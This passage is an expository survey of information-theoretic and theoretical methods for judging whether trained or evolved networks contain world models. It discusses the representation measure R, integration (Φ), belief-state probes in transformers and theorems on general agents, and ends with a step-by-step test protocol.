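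Redundancy may also make it hard to identify where predictive information comes from in a large recurrent system. *Shannon observables* (2025) uses a more scalable decomposition and reports that information transfer between brain regions at rest is generally highly redundant. If the same is true of trained networks, most of their predictive information will be available from several sources at once, and recordings of undisturbed activity will rarely show which source it came from.

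## Judging whether a network contains a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among its uses. It adds that a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions, can also count as implicitly containing a model. For a network that nobody designed as a model, it helps to separate four claims, because each needs different evidence. In the table, E stands for environment variables that the analyst has named, such as the direction of the next door.

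| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network is internally complex | Φ, multi-information, synergy | what its activity is about |
| Its states carry information about the world | mutual information between its states and E | whether the states only copy the input |
| That information exceeds the current input | the same, for someone who already knows the sensor readings | whether the network ever uses it |
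| The network uses it to predict or act | ablation, or changing the stored state during a run | whether it would still work in another environment |

Claims further down the table are harder to establish, but a network can satisfy them without being complex. Some of the perfect block-catching controllers stored the information they needed in two hidden units that never interacted, so their Φ was zero.

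### The measure R

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, define a representation as information about relevant features of the environment that an agent's internal states carry beyond what its sensors show. They use a camera to explain the second condition. A photograph matches the scene closely, but everything in it came through the sensor, so they don't count it as a representation. Their measure is

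R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S),

where S is the current sensor reading and M is the state of the hidden units and motors together, since motors can also hold memory. R is a conditional mutual information, like the one that detected the maze agent's memory.

The idealised maze shows how this differs from plain mutual information. Here E is the direction of the next door.

| Hidden bit | I(E;M) | R |
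| --- | --- | --- |
| stores the door signal after it has vanished | 1 | 1 |
| copies the door sensor while the signal is still on view | 1 | 0 |
| records whether the direction matches an unrelated, random sensor | 0 | 1 |
| blinks by itself | 0 | 0 |

The copying bit scores zero because the sensor already gives the direction. The matching bit gives no information about the direction by itself, but together with the sensor it gives the direction exactly, so R includes synergy between memory and input. Such synergy also occurs in evolved controllers. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) reports that I(E;M) is usually smaller than R in these controllers, which means that their internal states reveal more about the world in combination with the sensors than alone.

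A network can pass the R test fairly easily when its sensors are noisy. Suppose a sensor reports the door's direction correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors at each step. A hidden unit that merely keeps the previous reading then has an R of 0.21 bits, because the two readings together give more information about the direction than the current one alone. A camera that kept its last photograph could pass for the same reason, although the test is meant to exclude cameras.

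### R in evolved controllers

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a block-catching task. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally through a 20 × 20 world, and the agent has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. The agent has four sensors with a two-unit gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings identify the block's size, so the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments.

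Marstaller and colleagues described the environment with four bits: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the left or right, how large it is, and which way it is moving. This reduces 1,600 states of the world to 16. They acknowledge that the choice of bits reflects what they considered important. The current sensor reading fully determines the first bit, so that bit can't add anything to R. Hintze and colleagues later used only the other three.

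Markov brains and ordinary neural networks each evolved for 10,000 generations in 200 runs. Markov brains consist of logic gates like those in the maze controllers, while the neural networks consist of units that sum weighted inputs and apply a smooth S-shaped function. Both had ten hidden units, and evolution could change their connections. Eighteen of the Markov brains reached perfect fitness, while the best neural network made 77 of 80 decisions correctly.

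R rose during evolution in both kinds of network, but further in the Markov brains. R's rank correlation with fitness was 0.55 across the 200 final Markov brains and −0.10 across the final neural networks, the latter not significantly different from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that neural networks find it harder to form memories because their units can perform only one kind of operation.

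The way they measured the neural networks is another possible explanation. They converted each hidden unit's continuous activity to 0 or 1 according to its sign. They argue that this can't bias R because the effects of binning cancel, but those effects cancel only when the bins are very fine. With two bins per unit, information can be lost. For example, if a unit is at 0.2 when the block is on the left and 0.8 when it is on the right, it carries 1 bit, but both values become 1 and the measured information is zero. Merging states can lower R but never raise it, so the neural networks may have represented more than was measured. The comparison of the two kinds of network is therefore weaker evidence than the correlation within the Markov brains.

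Marstaller and colleagues also asked whether the internal states describe the present or the past. In both kinds of network, R rose when they measured it against the environment one step earlier instead of the present, peaked at two steps, and fell at three. They connect the peak with the two steps an agent needs to see which way a block is moving. But a block's size and direction stay the same throughout a trial, so the difference between the lags must come from the other two bits. One of these is whether a sensor was on, which the current reading determines for the present but not for earlier steps. Part of the peak could therefore come from simple memory of old sensor readings.

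### How representations spread over units

R can also be computed for one feature of the environment and one hidden unit at a time. Hintze and colleagues did this for Markov brains, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with units designed to keep information over many steps. They evolved 400 populations of each kind on a similar task and analysed only the 154 Markov brains, 130 simple recurrent networks and 64 LSTMs that performed it perfectly.

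A representation is "smeared" if one unit carries information about several features, or if one feature is spread over several units. To measure the first kind of smearing, the information a unit carries about each feature is compared for every pair of features, and the smaller values are added up. If a unit carries 0.2 bits about a block's direction, 0.3 about its size and 0.5 about its location, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A unit that represents only one feature scores zero. The same method measures how far each feature is spread over several units.

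By both measures, the Markov brains were the least smeared and the simple recurrent networks the most. Hintze and colleagues think the wiring may explain this, since logic gates can connect a few chosen units, whereas in the other two kinds of network nearly everything connects to everything else. When they replaced some sensor readings with random values, the Markov brains lost the least performance and the simple recurrent networks the most. Hintze and colleagues concluded that smeared representations make a network more vulnerable to noise.

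This conclusion goes further than the data. The line relating smearing to robustness runs through the averages of only three kinds of network, which differ in many other ways. The smearing scores also aren't divided by the total information, so a network that represents more can score higher for that reason alone. Like the minimum rule for redundancy, the scores compare only amounts of information. A better test would compare networks of the same kind that have similar R and performance but different amounts of smearing.

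An analyst who examines units one at a time could miss a representation distributed over many of them. Marstaller and colleagues make the same point about synergy, and note that finding the best group of units for each feature would require a search over groups, much like the search for the weakest partition when calculating Φ.

### Integration, content and use

Albantakis and colleagues argue that evolving networks become more integrated because they need to capture the causal structure of a rich environment. Their results partly support this, since Φ was highest in the task that required the most memory. On this view, an analyst can learn something about how a network fits its world from the network's transition table, without recording the environment.

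But that inference requires knowing that the network evolved under a demanding task, because Φ doesn't measure any relation between the network and the world. Two units that swap their states have a Φ of 2 bits whether one of those bits began as a door signal or as a random starting value. Matching complexity does compare activity in the environment with activity under unstructured input, but it doesn't identify what the activity represents either.

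Marstaller and colleagues therefore hold that a claim about representation has to name what is represented. Their comparison of Markov brains with neural networks supports this. As the Markov brains evolved, their motors became less predictable from the sensors and depended more on internal states. This happened much less in the neural networks, yet whole-minus-sum information was almost the same in both, so this measure of integration did not show which kind of network relied more on memory. In Langer and Ay's racetrack agents, integration between the hidden units even fell once successful agents had learned an accurate model.

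R depends on which variables the analyst names. If an agent tracks a block's distance but the analyst records only its size, R may be close to zero even though the agent's memory is excellent. A positive R can also mislead, because an internal state that tracks one feature will share information with any other feature that tends to vary with it.

Neither R nor Φ shows whether the network uses the information. If a hidden bit stores the door signal but connects to nothing else, R is still 1 bit. Hintze and colleagues suspect that their recurrent networks hold some information about the environment from the start but have to evolve ways to use it. This makes it hard to accept Marstaller and colleagues' suggestion that R helps distinguish information that is merely present from information that serves as a representation. In an earlier trial with fixed connections, their neural networks became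 fitter while R stayed roughly constant. That could easily happen if evolution was improving how the networks used information they already had.

Ablation addresses this gap. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) combines an information measure with a knockout analysis. However, a knockout can miss a representation that the network uses if another unit holds a copy, or it can damage performance for reasons unrelated to the stored information.

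### Beliefs as the target

In many environments, even a perfect observer can't know the true state. The best any agent can do is hold a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed. With the noisy door sensor, one reading of "left" justifies a 90% belief in "left", and two in a row justify 98.8%. This suggests comparing hidden units with the belief instead of the true state, because a measure shouldn't penalize a network for lacking information that its observations didn't contain.

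In 2022, Gaspard Lambrechts, Adrien Bolland and Damien Ernst estimated the mutual information between the hidden states of recurrent networks and the correct beliefs about the environment's state, as the networks learned by reinforcement in partly hidden environments. The mutual information rose during training for state variables that mattered to the task and fell for variables that didn't. The fall is evidence against the networks simply storing their whole history, which would preserve information about both. However, mutual information with a belief can include information from the current observation, so a strict test of memory would also condition on that observation.

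*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) addresses a similar question about transformers. The residual stream is the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. The transformers learned to predict sequences from artificial sources whose hidden states follow known rules, so researchers can calculate the correct belief after every sequence.

One of the sources has three hidden states. A belief about three states is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The correct beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal in that triangle. The experimenters recorded the final residual stream at every position and looked for a linear projection, a set of weighted sums of the activations, that would recover the beliefs. The projected activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. The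 belief pattern appeared more clearly in transformers with lower prediction error.

Comparing the arrangement of many internal states with the arrangement that a correct model requires provides more information than a single value in bits. Beliefs can also contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. Suppose a source emits two random bits and then their XOR. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the first, but an observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third symbol. A network whose internal state after the first bit depends on that bit holds information about symbols beyond the next one.

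The method is limited because experimenters need the correct beliefs to find the projection, and nobody can calculate those beliefs for ordinary text. A successful projection shows that the beliefs can be recovered from the activations, but not that later computation depends on them. Networks trained on a source with hidden states also do not always form such representations. For example, Allchin's reinforcement-learning agents failed to encode the state of most of the permutation automata he tested.

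### Whether general agents must have world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. They define this as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the present state and action. An analyst can extract the model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does, without examining any hidden units. For such agents, the paper's conclusion contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to it directly.

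Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time someone pushes it. An analyst tells the agent that it succeeds if it first steps left and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it first steps right and the door then opens more than k times. If k is 6, stepping left has about a 35% chance of success, so a good agent steps right. If k is 7, stepping left has a 62% chance, so it steps left. The analyst can infer from this switch that the median number of openings is 7, and therefore that the door opens about 70% of the time.

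The theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let n be the largest number of successive subgoals in the agent's goals, and suppose it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Then for a transition whose true probability is p, the error of the extracted value is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.25 for 10 subgoals, 0.075 for 100 and 0.024 for 1,000. Agents that can plan further ahead must therefore have more accurate models. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, the limit for 100 subgoals is 0.0047, nearly five times p, so an agent could be competent without having learned anything about that transition.

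This argument depends largely on the range of goals. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that assigns one action to each state for a single goal can carry at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information. The environment can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and an analyst can learn them all only by asking about many goals. Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes, whose choices don't narrow down the transition probabilities.

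They tested the extraction method in a random environment of this size. Their agents failed completely at some goals, however much training data they had, so the theorem's conditions did not hold. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work in practice, though the environment was very small.

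The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options achieves at least half the best possible probability of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about which option is better. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't act at random, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent has to master.

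Cifuentes points out that his extension to partly hidden environments leads to an odd result. An optimal agent must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After its first choice, it can do no better than move at random until the required transitions have happened. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in such an environment would not need to know anything about the underlying states. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

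*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent competent at every goal is generically unattainable when the world is much larger than the agent. It replaces the universal guarantee with a local one, in which good performance on a small set of checkable goals is enough to certify some of the transitions. This form of the argument seems more useful for real systems, since a robot may have a good model of its own building and none of the street outside.

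The theorem also differs from R in that it concerns what an agent's whole policy reveals about how the environment changes, whereas R measures what the agent's activity reveals about the environment's present state. An agent can therefore have an accurate world model even if its R is zero. When the sensors show the full state of the environment, the hidden units can add nothing, so R for the present state is zero for every agent, yet the theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent in that environment has an accurate world model. Conversely, the door-signal agent has information about where the next door is, but its single task doesn't guarantee that anyone could extract the maze's transition probabilities from its behaviour.

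Richens and colleagues prove that the model can be recovered from the policy, but they acknowledge that they don't show how, or whether, the agent uses it to plan. Their method may also miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly. An agent with an accurate model and a poor planner could fail the performance condition, even though an analyst might still find the model in its activations.

### A test protocol

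These approaches suggest a sequence of tests for a trained network. The maze controller with its memory in bit 9 can serve as an example for each test.

1. Name the variables before looking at the results. For bit 9, the variable is the direction of the next door. The analyst should add some features that vary in the maze but don't matter for the task, because a network that carries just as much information about those may simply be storing its input. If the environment is partly hidden, the correct belief is a fairer target than the true state. For a claim about how the environment changes, the target should be the next state given the present state and the action.

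2. Condition on the current input. This removes everything that a copy of the sensors would supply. R can't exceed H(E|S), the uncertainty that the sensors leave, so it makes sense to report it as a fraction of that amount. Bit 9 reaches 100% in the idealised maze, and the unit that kept one old reading of the noisy sensor reached 45%. To exclude echoes of recent readings, the analyst can also condition on the last few inputs, although this takes much more data.

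3. Compare with an untrained network. An untrained network with continuous units can give almost every input history its own internal state. With enough precision, R would then be as high as for a perfect memory, although nothing in the network is organised around doors. Restricting the comparison to what a simple readout can recover, such as a weighted sum of the units, comes closer to measuring information that the network could use. The readout has to be the same for both networks and tested on new data, or it may learn the task itself. Richens and colleagues warn that with trained readouts it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the readout or in both together.

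4. Intervene on the stored state. Disabling bit 9 should cause wrong turns, but so might many other kinds of damage. A more specific test is to flip the bit after the agent has left the doorway. If the agent then walks to the wall as usual and turns the wrong way, the bit controls the turn in the way that a stored door signal should. Flipping a bit that carries no door information provides a control. Richens and colleagues object that this kind of evidence risks circularity, because anyone who requires an agent to respond consistently to such changes has already assumed that it has a causal model. The objection applies when consistency is an assumption of the method. An experimenter who flips the bit can find that the agent ignores it, so the response is evidence.

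5. Test the network in a changed environment. A controller could pass the door signal along a chain of five units and turn when the signal reaches the end. It would pass every previous test in mazes where the next wall is always five steps away, and fail when the distance changes. Bit 9 keeps its value for as long as the walk takes. The analyst should recompute H(E|S) after each change, because the amount there is to know may have changed too.

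The kind of change determines what the last test can reveal. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Suppose a lamp and a door always change together. An agent can reach any goal in that environment by learning how the pair behaves, without learning which one controls the other. But if someone wedges the door open, the agent needs to know which controls the other to predict what the lamp will do.
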